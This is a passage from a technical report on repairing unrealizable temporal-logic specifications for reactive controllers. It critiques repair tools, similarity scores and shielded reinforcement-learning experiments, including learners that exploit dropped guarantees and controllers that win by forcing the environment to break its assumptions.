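Remembering only one set can make the heuristic delete more literals than necessary. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a path can reach a node by deleting literals 1 and 2 or literals 1 and 3. Both sets have two members, so the heuristic keeps the one it found first, {1, 2}. The rest of the route requires deleting 3 and 4, which brings the total to four. Keeping {1, 3} would have brought it to three. They also construct a family of graphs in which three deletions are enough but the number the heuristic makes can be arbitrarily large.

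The heuristic did much better on random graphs. Kim and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search in 200 tests at each of six sizes, from 9 to 529 nodes. Where the exhaustive search finished, the heuristic's answers were almost exactly optimal on average, and the worst was a third larger than the optimum. The heuristic took about two seconds on average at 529 nodes.

However, this comparison mainly covers the easier cases. At 529 nodes, the exhaustive search finished only 137 of the 200 tests within eight hours, and the solutions it found had at most five deletions. The heuristic's solutions across all 200 tests had up to 30 deletions, and it is unknown whether those large revisions were close to optimal.

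A revision at the smallest possible distance can still defeat the purpose of the task. Another example from Kim and colleagues has two objects and three locations, and only one object can move at a time. Object 2 must reach Location 3 after Object 1 has been placed there, which a user might require to stack one on the other. But Object 1 must also stay out of Location 3 until Object 2 moves in, so no plan satisfies both requirements. The heuristic deletes one literal, the condition that Object 1 is in Location 3. Object 1 then stays where it is while Object 2 moves back and forth, and the objects are never stacked.

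Deleting π4 from a transition may mean the robot skips a region it should have visited, and deleting ¬π2 may mean it enters one it should have avoided, but each deletion adds one to the distance.

### Rewriting clauses by genetic search

AuRUS, a tool by Brizzio and colleagues, searches a much larger space of repairs because it can rewrite any part of an LTL specification, including its assumptions. Its genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes new ones by altering and combining existing ones, and retains those with the highest scores.

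The search starts from copies of the original specification with an extra assumption, for instance that some input is true infinitely often. Mutation changes an operator or variable inside a clause, and crossover puts a piece of one specification into another. For example, two mutations turn the arbiter's G3 into mutual exclusion. Replacing a with "false" turns □(¬a → ¬g1 ∧ ¬g2) into □(¬g1 ∧ ¬g2), which forbids all grants. Changing "and" to "or" then gives □(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2), which forbids only simultaneous grants.

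The score of a candidate S′ for repairing a specification S is a weighted sum:

f(S′) = α · status(S′) + β · synSim(S, S′) + γ · semSim(S, S′)

The status is 1 if the candidate is satisfiable and realizable, 0.5 if it is satisfiable but unrealizable, and lower if parts of it are contradictory. The syntactic similarity synSim compares the formulas as text. It is the average of the fraction of subformulas in S that also appear in S′ and the fraction of subformulas in S′ that also appear in S.

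The semantic similarity semSim does the same with behaviours. Write #(S, k) for the number of traces of length k that satisfy S. Then

semSim(S, S′) = ½ · ( #(S ∧ S′, k) / #(S, k) + #(S ∧ S′, k) / #(S′, k) )

The first fraction is the share of the original specification's behaviours that the repair keeps. The second is the share of the repaired specification's behaviours that the original allowed.

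Brizzio and colleagues tried many weights and found that settings such as α = 0.7, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2 worked well. With these weights, the original specification scores 0.65, because it gets the full score for similarity but is unrealizable. A realizable specification that shared nothing with the original would score 0.7. Similarity therefore matters mostly for ranking candidates that are already realizable.

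### Counting traces with a matrix

Semantic similarity requires a count for every candidate, and exact counting is slow, so Brizzio and colleagues approximate the count. They translate the formula into an automaton and count the paths of length k that end in an accepting state. A matrix T records the number of transitions from each state to each other state, and the entries of T^k give the number of paths of length k.

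For □(p → ○q), the automaton has two states. In the first, q is not required at the current step, so all four combinations of p and q are possible. The two with p true lead to the second state, and the other two stay in the first. In the second state, q must hold, so only two combinations are possible, one leading to each state. The transition matrix has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and its fourth power has rows (54, 54) and (27, 27). The automaton starts in the first state and can accept in either, so the count for k = 4 is 54 + 54 = 108.

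The exact number is 351. The exact method counts lassos, which are finite sequences that loop back to an earlier point and repeat from there forever. One finite path can belong to several lassos.

Brizzio and colleagues argue that the approximation only needs to put formulas in the right order. They ranked ten sets of 50 random formulas using both the approximation and exact counting, with k = 10. The rankings agreed on nine sets, and on the tenth, two formulas were out of place. The approximation took two seconds per set, while exact counting took 1 to 2.5 hours. However, the similarity score uses ratios between counts, and a method can rank formulas correctly while getting the ratios wrong. The test also used only formulas small enough for exact counting.

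### Hundreds of repairs

Brizzio and colleagues ran AuRUS ten times on each of 26 unrealizable specifications, stopping each run after 1,000 candidates or two hours. Every run found at least one realizable repair, and for most specifications the average run found hundreds, including 467 for the arbiter and 481 for the mine pump, in about fifteen minutes each. Randomly mutating the original specifications, without a score to guide the search, produced on average 23 times fewer repairs.

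A few specifications were much harder to repair. AuRUS found an average of only three repairs for two of the students' robot specifications, and four for one large arbiter. These specifications have many guarantees and need many changes to become realizable.

When Brizzio and colleagues removed realizability from the score, the search did about as badly as random mutation, or worse. For the arbiter, the mine pump and two other specifications, some of AuRUS's repairs were equivalent to ones people had proposed by hand. But the evaluation measured only how many repairs the tool found, how quickly it found them, and how similar they were to the original specification, not whether an engineer would accept them.

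### What the similarity score rewards

If a repair only weakens a specification, every trace that satisfied S still satisfies S′. Then S ∧ S′ is equivalent to S, and the first fraction in semSim equals 1. The score becomes

semSim(S, S′) = ½ · ( 1 + #(S, k) / #(S′, k) )

which is at least 0.5 however many new behaviours the repair permits. A replacement that forbids some of the old behaviours has no such floor.

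The running examples show how much this matters. This report's own calculation uses exact counts of finite sequences with k = 20, the length that Brizzio and colleagues use. For the arbiter, it includes only the safety clauses, which leaves out G1 and G2. The arbiter has five variables, so there are 32 combinations of values at each step. G3 allows 20 of them, 16 with the resource available and 4 with it unavailable and no grants. Deleting G3 allows all 32. Replacing it with mutual exclusion allows 24, of which G3 also allowed 16. The choices at different steps are independent, so each 20-step count is the one-step count raised to the power 20. Deletion scores ½ · (1 + (20/32)²⁰), and replacement scores ½ · ((16/20)²⁰ + (16/24)²⁰).

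| Repair | Allowed per step before | Allowed per step after | Shared | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter: delete G3 | 20 | 32 | 20 | 0.500 |
| Arbiter: replace G3 with mutual exclusion | 20 | 24 | 16 | 0.006 |
| Mine pump: delete P1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.500 |
| Mine pump: delete P2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.500 |
| Mine pump: add the methane exception to P1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.506 |

Deleting G3 scores about 85 times as high as replacing it, even though deletion permits every behaviour that the replacement permits and also allows simultaneous grants. The replacement is a poor repair, as the previous section showed, but deletion is worse by every measure except similarity.

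The mine pump repairs have almost identical scores, although only the methane exception rules out avoidable violations. With γ = 0.2, the two deletions have the same total score, and the exception scores only about 0.001 higher.

Longer traces make this worse, because even a small increase in what each step allows multiplies into a huge number of new traces over 20 steps. The second fraction then falls close to zero for nearly every weakening of this kind, so the score cannot distinguish a narrow exception from a deletion.

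All these methods measure how much a repair changes the specification, in clauses, literals or traces, but not how much harm the change could allow. Measured in traces, a repair that permits one new trace containing an explosion is a smaller change than one that permits a million new traces differing only in when an idle process gets a grant.

### Leaving the choice to an expert

The people who built these tools could fairly say they never meant the tools to make the final choice. Brizzio and colleagues rely on expert review, and Kim and colleagues want to tell users what a robot can achieve so that they can choose among feasible plans. Könighofer and colleagues give the expert the most help in understanding the conflict. As with the *Spectra* tools, the expert can play against a counterstrategy and see, by losing, why no controller could have won.

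This reply works if the expert sees the right candidates, but an expert cannot read 467 versions of an arbiter with equal care. When Brizzio and colleagues assess the quality of AuRUS's output, they look at the ten highest-ranked repairs, as the ones an engineer might be shown. The ranking uses the similarity score, so a bias in the score affects which repairs the expert reads. Likewise, an engineer who stops a diagnosis algorithm early sees the deletion of one availability clause and may never see the set of ten response clauses. When a system repairs its specification during operation, as in the adaptive shields described earlier, there may be no time for an expert to review any candidates.

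### Telling the algorithm what matters

An engineer can give the algorithm some of this judgment in advance. The simplest way is to protect a clause so that no repair may change it. The core-finding methods need almost no modification, because the protected clauses stay in the specification during every check and the search looks for conflicts among the rest. G1 and G2 each conflict with G3 on their own, so protecting G3 leaves {G1, G2} as the only minimal correction set. The engineer can then look for a way to weaken those two slightly. Andrew's critical property gives finer control, because it limits how far a repair may weaken a clause.

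Weights are more flexible. Kim and colleagues describe an extension of their method, also from 2014, that gives each proposition a preference level. One version minimises the sum of the levels a revision removes, and another minimises the highest level removed. Applied to clauses, the two can give opposite answers. Suppose the availability clause has level 5 and each response clause has level 1. With two processes, both versions keep the availability clause. With six, the response clauses' levels add up to 6, so the first version deletes the availability clause. The second keeps it for any number of processes, but does not distinguish between deleting one response clause and deleting all of them, as long as both repairs work.

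If the protected clauses already contain a core, no repair is possible without changing one of them or adding an assumption. For example, an engineer who protects both P1 and P2 can get a mine pump controller only if the repair adds the assumption that high water and methane never occur together.

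## What a learning agent does when a guarantee is dropped

An engineer can rely on that assumption at design time and then find that the mine violates it. The researchers who built the adaptive shield described earlier tested this case with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total reward. They trained agents under shields that enforced different guarantees, then moved the agents to a simulated mine where high water and methane could occur together.

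### The simulated mine

The experiments use the two mine pump guarantees with a one-step delay, because the pump reacts one step after the sensors:

- P1 = □(highwater → ○pump)
- P2 = □(methane → ○¬pump)

If high water and methane occur together at step t, P1 and P2 conflict at step t + 1. Dropping P1 to resolve the conflict risks a flood, and dropping P2 risks an explosion.

Water flows into the simulated mine at 0, 0.5 or 2 units per step, and the rate changes at random times. The water counts as high at 10 units and cannot rise above 18. One step of pumping removes 6 units. Methane lasts four steps on average, with gaps averaging six steps, so it is present about 40% of the time.

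Each step of pumping lowers the agent's score by the price of electricity, which is 1 or 4. Switching the pump on or off subtracts a small amount, and each step of high water subtracts 1. Scores are therefore negative, and those closer to zero are better. Pumping in methane carries no extra penalty, so an agent has no reason to avoid it unless a shield enforces P2.

### Repairing the shield during operation

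The adaptive shield starts from the winning region, the set of states from which the system can still meet its specification whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in that region. When high water and methane coincide, the shield has no action it can permit.

A monitor watches for violations of the assumptions. When it detects one, it pauses the agent and starts a repair procedure called SpecRepair. Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers*, proposed the underlying algorithm, which combines a program that learns logical rules from examples with a synthesis tool. For the mine pump, it works like this:

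1. **Weaken the assumptions.** The rule learner looks for weaker assumptions that allow the sequence of events the monitor has just recorded. The simplest option is to delete the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
2. **Check realizability.** If the synthesis tool finds that the original guarantees are still realizable, the repair needs no further weakening. In the mine they are not.
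3. **Extract a counterstrategy.** The environment produces high water and methane together, and whatever the pump does next breaks a clause.
4. **Weaken the guarantees.** The rule learner looks for weaker guarantees that this counterstrategy cannot defeat. The tool checks the result, and a new counterstrategy can start another round.
5. **Recompute the shield.** The tool computes the winning region of the repaired specification, and the agent resumes under the new shield.

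Step 4 could weaken either clause. The researchers assume that running the pump when methane is present is the greater danger, so they keep P2 and replace P1 with □(highwater ∧ ¬methane → ○pump). This is the methane exception discussed earlier, with the delay added.

They describe the repair as autonomous, but this choice depends on a human judgment about explosions and floods that is not part of their correctness conditions. Those conditions require a sound repair to allow the observed events, be realizable, and leave the assumptions and guarantees no stronger than before. Deleting P2 would satisfy all of them.

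Buckworth and colleagues report that their algorithm found realizable specifications for almost all of their benchmark cases. Georgescu and colleagues object that the algorithm stops at the first workable repair. On the arbiter, it deletes G3 even though another repair in its search space would have kept every guarantee. This is a bigger problem during operation, because the first repair goes straight into the shield.

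### Rewards and compliance in deployment

The learners were deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the future reward of each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Each trained for 200,000 steps, repeated with ten random seeds, in a mine where high water and methane never coincided. They then ran 20 evaluation episodes in a mine where the two could coincide. Each shield stayed in place throughout, although the adaptive one could change its clauses.

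An episode counts as compliant if it satisfies P2 and the repaired P1 at every step, so a single breach makes it a failure.

| Agent | What the shield enforces | Reward | Compliant episodes | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | Nothing | −672 | 0% | – |
| DQN, Static 1 | P1 | −669 | 0% | 1% |
| DQN, Static 2 | P2 | −814 | 0% | 40% |
| DQN, pass-through shield | P1 and P2, unless they conflict | −747 | 0% | 40% |
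| DQN, adaptive shield | P1 and P2, then P2 and the repaired P1 | −765 | 100% | 19% |
| Fixed controller | P2 and the repaired P1 | −1,018 | 100% | – |

The paper's set-up section says that Static 1 drops P1 and Static 2 drops P2, but its discussion of the results says the reverse. The table uses the second version because the separate figures for each clause support it. In deployment, the agent under Static 1 kept P1 in every episode and P2 in none, and the agent under Static 2 did the opposite. Static 1 also replaced only 1% of actions, whereas a shield that enforced P2 would have to step in often if the agent ignored methane.

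The agent therefore scored about 96 points more with P2 dropped than with the adaptive shield. Each score has a standard error of about 7, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The zero compliance under Static 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Static 1 forces the pump to run when high water and methane coincide. Even an agent that otherwise avoided methane would then fail the episode. Comparing Static 1 with the pass-through shield shows more clearly what the agent did with its freedom. The pass-through shield enforces both clauses except when they conflict, and then it lets the agent's action through.

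Static 1 and the pass-through shield differ mainly when there is methane but no high water. Static 1 lets the agent pump then, and the pass-through shield does not. Their rewards differ by about 78 points, which is more than six standard errors. The pass-through and adaptive shields differ only when there is both high water and methane. Their rewards differ by about 18 points, which could be chance.

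So most of the extra reward seems to have come from avoidable violations. The engineer drops P2 to resolve a conflict that arises only when methane and high water occur together, but the agent gains mainly by running the pump when there is methane and no high water. The comparison is approximate because each agent trained separately and may have learned different behavior. The size of the effect also depends on the reward used here.

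### Why a learner uses freedom that a fixed controller may not

After P1 was deleted, the synthesis tool produced a controller that left the pump permanently off, although nothing in the synthesis favored controllers that violate P1. When an agent learns from reward, the reward can favor violating the dropped clause.

Let R be the remaining clauses and c the dropped one, and suppose some policy satisfies both. Let V(R) be the highest expected reward of any policy that satisfies R, and V(R ∧ c) the highest among those that also satisfy c. Dropping c can only add to the allowed policies, so V(R) ≥ V(R ∧ c). If V(R) is strictly greater, every policy that achieves it breaks c with positive probability, so an optimal learner will too, even though the remaining clauses don't require it.

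P2 is this kind of clause. At the average rate of inflow, the pump needs to run about one step in nine. An agent that ignored methane when choosing those steps would pump in methane about 4% of the time. The unshielded agent and the agent under Static 1 spent about 5% of deployment outside the winning region, so most of their steps were acceptable, even though no episode was compliant.

The same pursuit of reward can also be useful. The learner under the adaptive shield earned about 253 points more than the fixed controller synthesized from the repaired specification, and both were fully compliant. When the water isn't high and there is no methane, the clauses allow the pump to be on or off, so a learner can pump while electricity is cheap, or just after methane clears, before the water gets high.

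However, reward does not explain the violations that occurred when P1 was dropped. Under Static 2, the agent left the pump off during high water without methane at least once in every episode, and all of these violations were avoidable. Yet it earned about 49 points less than the agent under the adaptive shield, which had to obey P2 and also pump when the water was high and there was no methane.

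An optimal learner could not lose reward from having more choices, so this agent must have learned a poor policy. Forcing it to pump would have helped. P1 also doesn't seem to have reduced the other learners' reward, since the agent under Static 1 scored about the same as the unshielded one. This may be because waiting for cheap electricity saves 3 per step of pumping but takes a little over three steps on average, and each step of high water carries a penalty of 1.

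In the experiment, a learner broke P1 in every episode and earned less as a result, even though the reward already discouraged high water. An engineer choosing which clause to drop therefore can't rely on the reward to make deleting P1 safe.

The replacement rates also suggest that an agent trained under a shield may not learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks. Static 2 can replace an action only when the agent tries to pump while methane is present, which is about 40% of the time. A replacement rate of 40% therefore means that the agent tried to pump at nearly every step with methane. The reward does not penalize blocked attempts, so training gives the agent little reason to stop making them.

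If an engineer removed P2 from that shield after training, the pump would probably run through most periods of methane, at least until the agent learned something else. The engineer could not have predicted this from good behaviour under the old shield, because the agent would have been choosing to run the pump all along and the shield would have been blocking it.

Two constrained learners, which use adjustable cost limits instead of a shield, satisfied P1 in at most 1% of episodes in deployment.

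### What counts as compliance

The adaptive shield has a perfect score because the researchers defined success as meeting the repaired guarantees. The agent still violates the original P1 whenever high water and methane coincide, because the new shield keeps the pump off.

The original guarantees would be a poor measure because no controller can satisfy both when the hazards coincide, so every agent would be penalised for something unavoidable. But the repaired guarantees also reflect a decision to prefer a flood to an explosion. If SpecRepair had instead added an exception to P2, allowing the pump to run in methane when the water was high, the resulting shield would have scored perfectly against its own guarantees but failed against the ones the researchers used.

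The compliance figure therefore mainly confirms that the shield enforced the clauses it was built to enforce. It cannot show whether SpecRepair weakened the right clause.

The separate figures for each clause need equally careful reading. The adaptive agent kept both guarantees in every deployment episode. This would be impossible under the original P1 once the hazards coincided, so the figures for P1 must refer to the repaired version. The researchers note that the agent under the pass-through shield also kept P1 in every episode, and conclude from this that pumping during a conflict earns the most reward. But the repaired P1 does not apply during a conflict, so this figure does not support their conclusion.

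An episode also counts as a success if the mine floods while methane persists. At the fastest inflow, the water can rise from 10 units to the limit of 18 in four steps, and about 32% of methane periods last longer than that. Throughout such a period, P2 requires the pump to stay off and the repaired P1 requires nothing, so the mine can fill to the limit without a violation. The reward would not reflect how serious the flooding was, because the penalty for high water is the same at 18 units as at 10. Reporting the peak water level and the time spent in high water would show how much flooding the exception allows.

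The researchers also consider a stronger specification, which requires every period of high water to end eventually. This is unrealizable if the environment can keep methane in the mine forever, because P2 would then keep the pump off forever. To make it realizable, they add an assumption:

□◇(¬methane ∧ ○¬methane)

This means the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps infinitely often. The specification already assumes that the water will eventually fall below the threshold if the pump runs for two consecutive steps. Because the pump reacts one step late, two methane-free steps allow it to run during the next two. The repaired P1 then forces the pump to run as long as the water stays high, so the flood ends.

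If the shield enforced only P2, the agent could waste every one of these opportunities, since the shield only keeps liveness goals achievable.

The assumption also sets no limit on how long a flood may last. Methane could remain for a thousand steps between two brief gaps without violating the assumption. A monitor can only warn that no gap has occurred for a long time.

### Giving up rescues in Seaquest

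In the second experiment, the conflict is between oxygen and distance. Seaquest is an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots enemies and returns to the surface for air. The specification requires the submarine never to run out of oxygen. The specification's four rescue goals require the submarine to keep reaching divers at depths of 24, 44, 68 and 92.

A full tank holds 64 units of oxygen and normally loses one per step. The submarine can move 4 units of depth per step, so a trip to depth 92 and back takes 46 steps. In deployment, the researchers made the oxygen fall by two units per step once it reached 48. A full tank then lasts 40 steps, 16 at the normal rate and 24 at the faster one.

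The submarine can no longer reach the deepest divers, but a trip to depth 68 still takes only 34 steps. If the faster rate continued into the next dive, a full tank would last 32 steps, and depth 68 would be out of reach too. In one version of the researchers' account, all the rescue goals remain achievable after the fault. In another, the repair weakened the goals for depths the submarine could no longer reach. The arithmetic supports the second version, though the repair keeps the oxygen clause in both.

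The researchers trained agents for up to 10 million steps on each of five seeds, using proximal policy optimization, which gradually adjusts a policy towards actions that have earned more reward. Without a shield, the agents ran out of oxygen in more than 80% of training episodes. These failures were avoidable because the original specification was realizable and the assumptions held during training.

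| Shield | Training score | Deployment score | Episodes without running out of oxygen in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, considers oxygen but not depth | 377 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Static, assumes the normal oxygen rate | 224 | 0 | 0% |
| Repaired before training | 262 | 76 | 100% |
| Adaptive | 225 | 59 | 100% |

The adaptive shield scored about as well in deployment as the one repaired in advance, given the large standard errors. Both scored much lower than in training. The researchers suggest that the faster oxygen loss left less time to collect rewards, and that the agents may have memorised routes that no longer worked.

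The naive shield allowed fewer actions than the static one but led to a much higher training score. As in the mine, tighter constraints sometimes helped an imperfect learner.

The success figures cover oxygen but not rescues. Because the rescue goals are liveness clauses, an agent could stop rescuing divers at every depth, including depths it can still reach, and keep a perfect compliance score. The game score would not show whether the agent still rescues divers either, because it combines rescues with points for shooting enemies.

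## Adding an assumption instead of dropping a guarantee

In both experiments, the specification was realizable only because of an assumption that later failed. Engineers often add such assumptions deliberately to repair a specification, keeping every guarantee and requiring more of the environment. For the arbiter, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest assuming □◇a, meaning that the resource is available infinitely often, because an environment that never makes it available is not necessarily realistic. With this assumption, an arbiter that serves waiting processes in turn whenever a is true meets all three guarantees.

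### What an added assumption gives up

The repaired specification is □◇a → (G1 ∧ G2 ∧ G3), which leaves G1, G2 and G3 as they were written. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so if a is true only finitely often, the arbiter satisfies the specification even if it violates all three guarantees.

Adding an assumption ψ changes the specification from "A implies G" to "A and ψ imply G", which is equivalent to "A implies (ψ implies G)". The repair therefore weakens every guarantee, including those that had nothing to do with the conflict.

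How much freedom this gives a controller depends on whether it can detect that the assumption has failed. It can never detect a failure of □◇a, because at any point the environment can still make the resource available infinitely often afterwards. If the arbiter grants while the resource is unavailable and the environment then does this, the arbiter violates G3 even though the assumption holds. So every arbiter that realizes the repaired specification satisfies G3 on every input sequence.

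G1 and G2 are less secure. Suppose an arbiter grants only at every thousandth step at which the resource is available. It meets all three guarantees if the resource keeps coming back. But if process 1 makes a request and the resource is available for only 100 steps before disappearing forever, process 1 never gets a grant. The arbiter could have avoided this violation by granting at any of those 100 steps. The weakened response clause from earlier would have ruled out this arbiter, because it requires a grant by the first step at which the resource is available.

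Safety assumptions are riskier because the controller can detect when they fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes an arbiter that must answer every request in the same step under mutual exclusion, which is possible if the two processes never request together. If they do so even once, the plain implication lets the arbiter ignore all later requests, and a tool that looks for small circuits may produce an arbiter that does. In the same way, if high water and methane occurred together once, the mine pump's controller would be released from both guarantees forever, whereas the methane exception to P1 suspends one guarantee for one step.

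### The strict reading in GR(1)

GR(1) restricts assumptions and guarantees to initial conditions, safety clauses about the current and next step, and liveness clauses of the form □◇p. In addition to the plain implication from assumptions to guarantees, tools for GR(1) usually require that the system break no safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption.

An example from Bloem and colleagues shows the difference. A process sends requests r, and the system must grant each one at the next step, □(r → ○g). There are two assumptions:

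- □◇r: the process makes infinitely many requests.
- □(r → ○(¬r W g)): after a request, it makes no further request until it gets a grant.

Under the plain reading, the system can win by never granting anything. After its first request, the process must either make no more requests, which breaks the first assumption, or request again without a grant, which breaks the second. Under the strict reading, the system loses because it breaks its safety guarantee one step after the first request, before the process has broken any safety assumption.

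The strict reading does not help if the guarantee is a liveness clause. With □(r → ◇g) in place of □(r → ○g), the system can again win by never granting, since no finite delay violates the guarantee.

A specification can also be realizable under the plain reading but unrealizable under the strict one. In an example from Ehlers, the environment must set a signal q at least once every two rounds and may set it only while the system's signal r is true. A system that keeps r false for two rounds leaves the environment with no legal move. The guarantees forbid this, but under the plain reading the system can break them first and still win once the environment's assumptions fail. The strict reading doesn't allow this, so the specification is unrealizable. An added assumption can therefore appear to repair a specification when it only lets the system win by forcing the environment to violate its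 assumptions.

### Finding assumptions from counterstrategies

An engineer who doesn't know which assumption is missing can look for it in the counterstrategy. In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, Alur, Moarref and Topcu automate this search:

1. The synthesis tool computes a counterstrategy as a graph, where each state fixes the values of the inputs.
2. The algorithm looks for facts that hold on every path through the graph. A path might always reach a certain state, always end up staying within a certain group of states, or always make a certain transition.
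3. It translates these facts into formulas about input variables that the engineer has selected.
4. It negates each formula. The counterstrategy violates the result, so adding it as an assumption rules that counterstrategy out.
5. It discards candidates that contradict the existing assumptions and checks whether any of the others makes the specification realizable. If not, it computes a new counterstrategy and repeats the process, up to a depth the engineer sets.

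The arbiter's counterstrategy has two states. In the first, r1 is true and a is false. In the second, which repeats forever, both are false. If the engineer selects only the variable a, the algorithm's three kinds of fact lead to three candidates:

- □a: the resource is always available.
- □(¬a → ○a): it is never unavailable twice in a row.
- □◇a: it is available infinitely often.

Each of them makes the arbiter realizable. The first two both imply the third, so □◇a asks least of the environment.

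If the engineer selects the request variables instead, one candidate assumption is □¬r1, meaning that process 1 never makes a request. The environment can then use the same counterstrategy with process 2, so a second round can add □¬r2. The specification is now realizable with all three guarantees intact, but a useless arbiter that never grants anything satisfies it, because the assumptions rule out all requests.

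The published case studies produced similar suggestions. In one, Alur and colleagues took the specification of an on-chip bus and removed the assumption that the device serving a request is ready infinitely often. The algorithm recovered this assumption, but it also proposed a repair under which one component could never request the bus after the first step.

Their other case study is the three-floor lift from the section on repair algorithms. If nobody calls the lift, it can never reach the upper floors. The algorithm processed one counterstrategy and generated three candidate assumptions, one of which contradicted the existing ones. Under one of the remaining two, somebody presses a button infinitely often. Under the other, somebody presses one after every step without a request. Alur and colleagues consider the first more reasonable.

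Adding that assumption weakens the specification very little. The specification already assumes that a request stays active until the lift answers it. If the lift never answered a call from the third floor, that button would stay pressed forever, so the new assumption would hold and the lift would still have to meet its guarantees. The guarantees lapse only if the lift has answered every request and nobody calls it again. Deleting the requirements to visit the upper floors weakens the specification more, because the lift could then skip those visits even while people keep calling it.

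To choose the right variables, the engineer needs some idea of what is missing. Cavezza and Alrajeh object in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016) that a poor choice leads to assumptions that miss the cause of the conflict and restrict the environment needlessly. Their method derives assumptions from an unrealizable core and doesn't require the engineer to choose variables.

Adding assumptions one at a time can also leave some that are no longer needed. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) gives an example in which a client requests data and can also send a signal to clear it. The controller must provide valid data infinitely often, but data cannot be valid while the clear signal is on, so a client that keeps clearing defeats every controller. The interpolation method first adds the assumption that the clear signal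 is off infinitely often. This isn't enough, so it adds a second assumption that whenever the data is not valid, the clear signal is off at the next step. The second assumption is sufficient by itself. Cavezza and colleagues record which counterstrategies each assumption rules out and remove any assumption if the others already rule out the same counterstrategies.

They aim for short, weak assumptions because a controller that relies on weaker assumptions works in more environments. But a weak assumption isn't necessarily plausible. The remaining assumption in this example refers to the valid signal, which the controller sets. By keeping the data invalid, the controller can forbid the client to clear it at the next step, and a real client may not be designed to follow this rule.

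Later methods avoid examining the counterstrategy state by state. *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, 2019) presents two algorithms that work on whole sets of states at once. One can suggest many different repairs but sometimes finds none where one exists. The other always finds a repair when one exists but suggests only one. The engineer then has no alternatives to compare it with, which makes it harder to recognize and reject a bad repair like "nobody ever makes a request".

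### When the system makes the assumption false

An assumption can be true of the world until the controller interferes. Suppose a courier robot carries parcels through a corridor. A sensor sets the input clear to true when the corridor is empty. The output in means that the robot is in the corridor, and deliver means that it hands over a parcel. The robot may enter only when the corridor is clear, and each delivery requires a new trip through it. The main guarantee is □◇deliver, and there are two assumptions:

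- □◇clear: the corridor is clear infinitely often.
- □(in → ○¬clear): if the robot is in the corridor, the sensor doesn't report it as clear at the next step.

The specification is realizable, since the robot can wait for a clear corridor, drive through and deliver. But the robot can also wait until the corridor is clear and then park in it. The sensor then never reports a clear corridor again, so the assumption □◇clear is false and the robot no longer has to make any deliveries. The strict reading allows this too, because parking breaks no safety guarantee.

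Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of six cells in which a robot and a moving obstacle must both keep passing through the middle. The assumption is that the obstacle visits two corners infinitely often. If the obstacle doesn't move straight away, the controller from the GR(1) tool slugs sends the robot into the middle passage and leaves it there. The obstacle can then no longer reach one of its corners, which violates the assumption, so the robot never has to visit its own corners again.

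*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) traces the sabotage to two features of GR(1) synthesis. First, the algorithm counts a position where the environment has no legal move as an immediate win. The finished controller prioritizes the wins that the search found first, so it may head for such a position rather than the robot's goal. Second, the algorithm lets a robot wait for the environment to do something without checking whether the robot is preventing it.

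### Testing for well-separation

Klein and Pnueli called a specification well-separated if the system cannot force the environment to violate the assumptions. The test replaces the system's guarantees with □◇false, which nothing can satisfy. If the system can still win from some reachable state, it must be winning by making the assumptions fail.

The courier still wins by parking when an impossible guarantee replaces □◇deliver, so its specification is not well-separated. The repaired arbiter's specification is well-separated, because no grant can stop the environment from making the resource available.

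Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, developed tools that run this kind of test, show how the system can force a violation, and find a minimal set of assumptions responsible. For the courier, this set contains both assumptions, since the robot cannot make either fail without the other. Maoz and Ringert evaluated the tools on 79 specifications and found that the problem was common.

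A specification that fails the test can still produce a controller that doesn't force the environment to violate its assumptions, so some engineers also inspect the controller itself. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesize supervisors that select a robot's next action when an earlier one succeeds or fails. One way of writing the assumptions about retried actions produced realizable specifications whose controllers could enter cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their software only issues a warning when a specification isn't well-separated, but it blocks the deployment of a controller that contains such a cycle.

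### Preventing the system from cheating

The simplest remedy is to write assumptions only about things the system cannot affect, and to check this for all the assumptions together. In the courier's specification, □◇clear mentions only an input, but the second assumption ties that input to the robot's position, which the system controls.

Deleting the second assumption makes the specification well-separated, because a parked robot can now lose to an environment that keeps reporting a clear corridor. But the specification no longer describes the building correctly. A controller could drive the robot into the corridor and wait there for the sensor to report it as clear before leaving. That report always comes eventually in the formal game, but in the building the robot is blocking the corridor, so it would wait forever.

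A better version adds an input, blocked, which is true only when something other than the robot is in the way, and assumes □◇¬blocked. This requires a sensor that can tell the robot from other obstacles. It also assumes that people's movements don't depend on the robot, which is false if somebody with a trolley is stuck behind it.

Another option keeps the dependencies but requires that the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the system does. A synthesis tool can check this by swapping the roles of the two players. Bloem and colleagues call this condition rather strong. The courier's original specification fails it because a badly behaved robot could park in the corridor, even though a good robot would leave.

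Rewriting assumptions to close each loophole can take a lot of work. Ehlers and colleagues describe a door that opens infinitely often, but never while the robot stands close to it on the inside. The robot can keep the door shut by standing there forever. An exception for this case would close the loophole, but they argue that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and that listing them all would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

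Another approach changes the synthesis algorithm so that it produces only cooperative controllers. A cooperative controller must satisfy the original specification and, at every point, leave some possible future in which the environment meets all its assumptions. The algorithm removes moves that leave the environment with no legal reply, and it allows waiting only if progress remains possible. A cooperative courier could stay in the corridor for an hour, but it could not park there forever.

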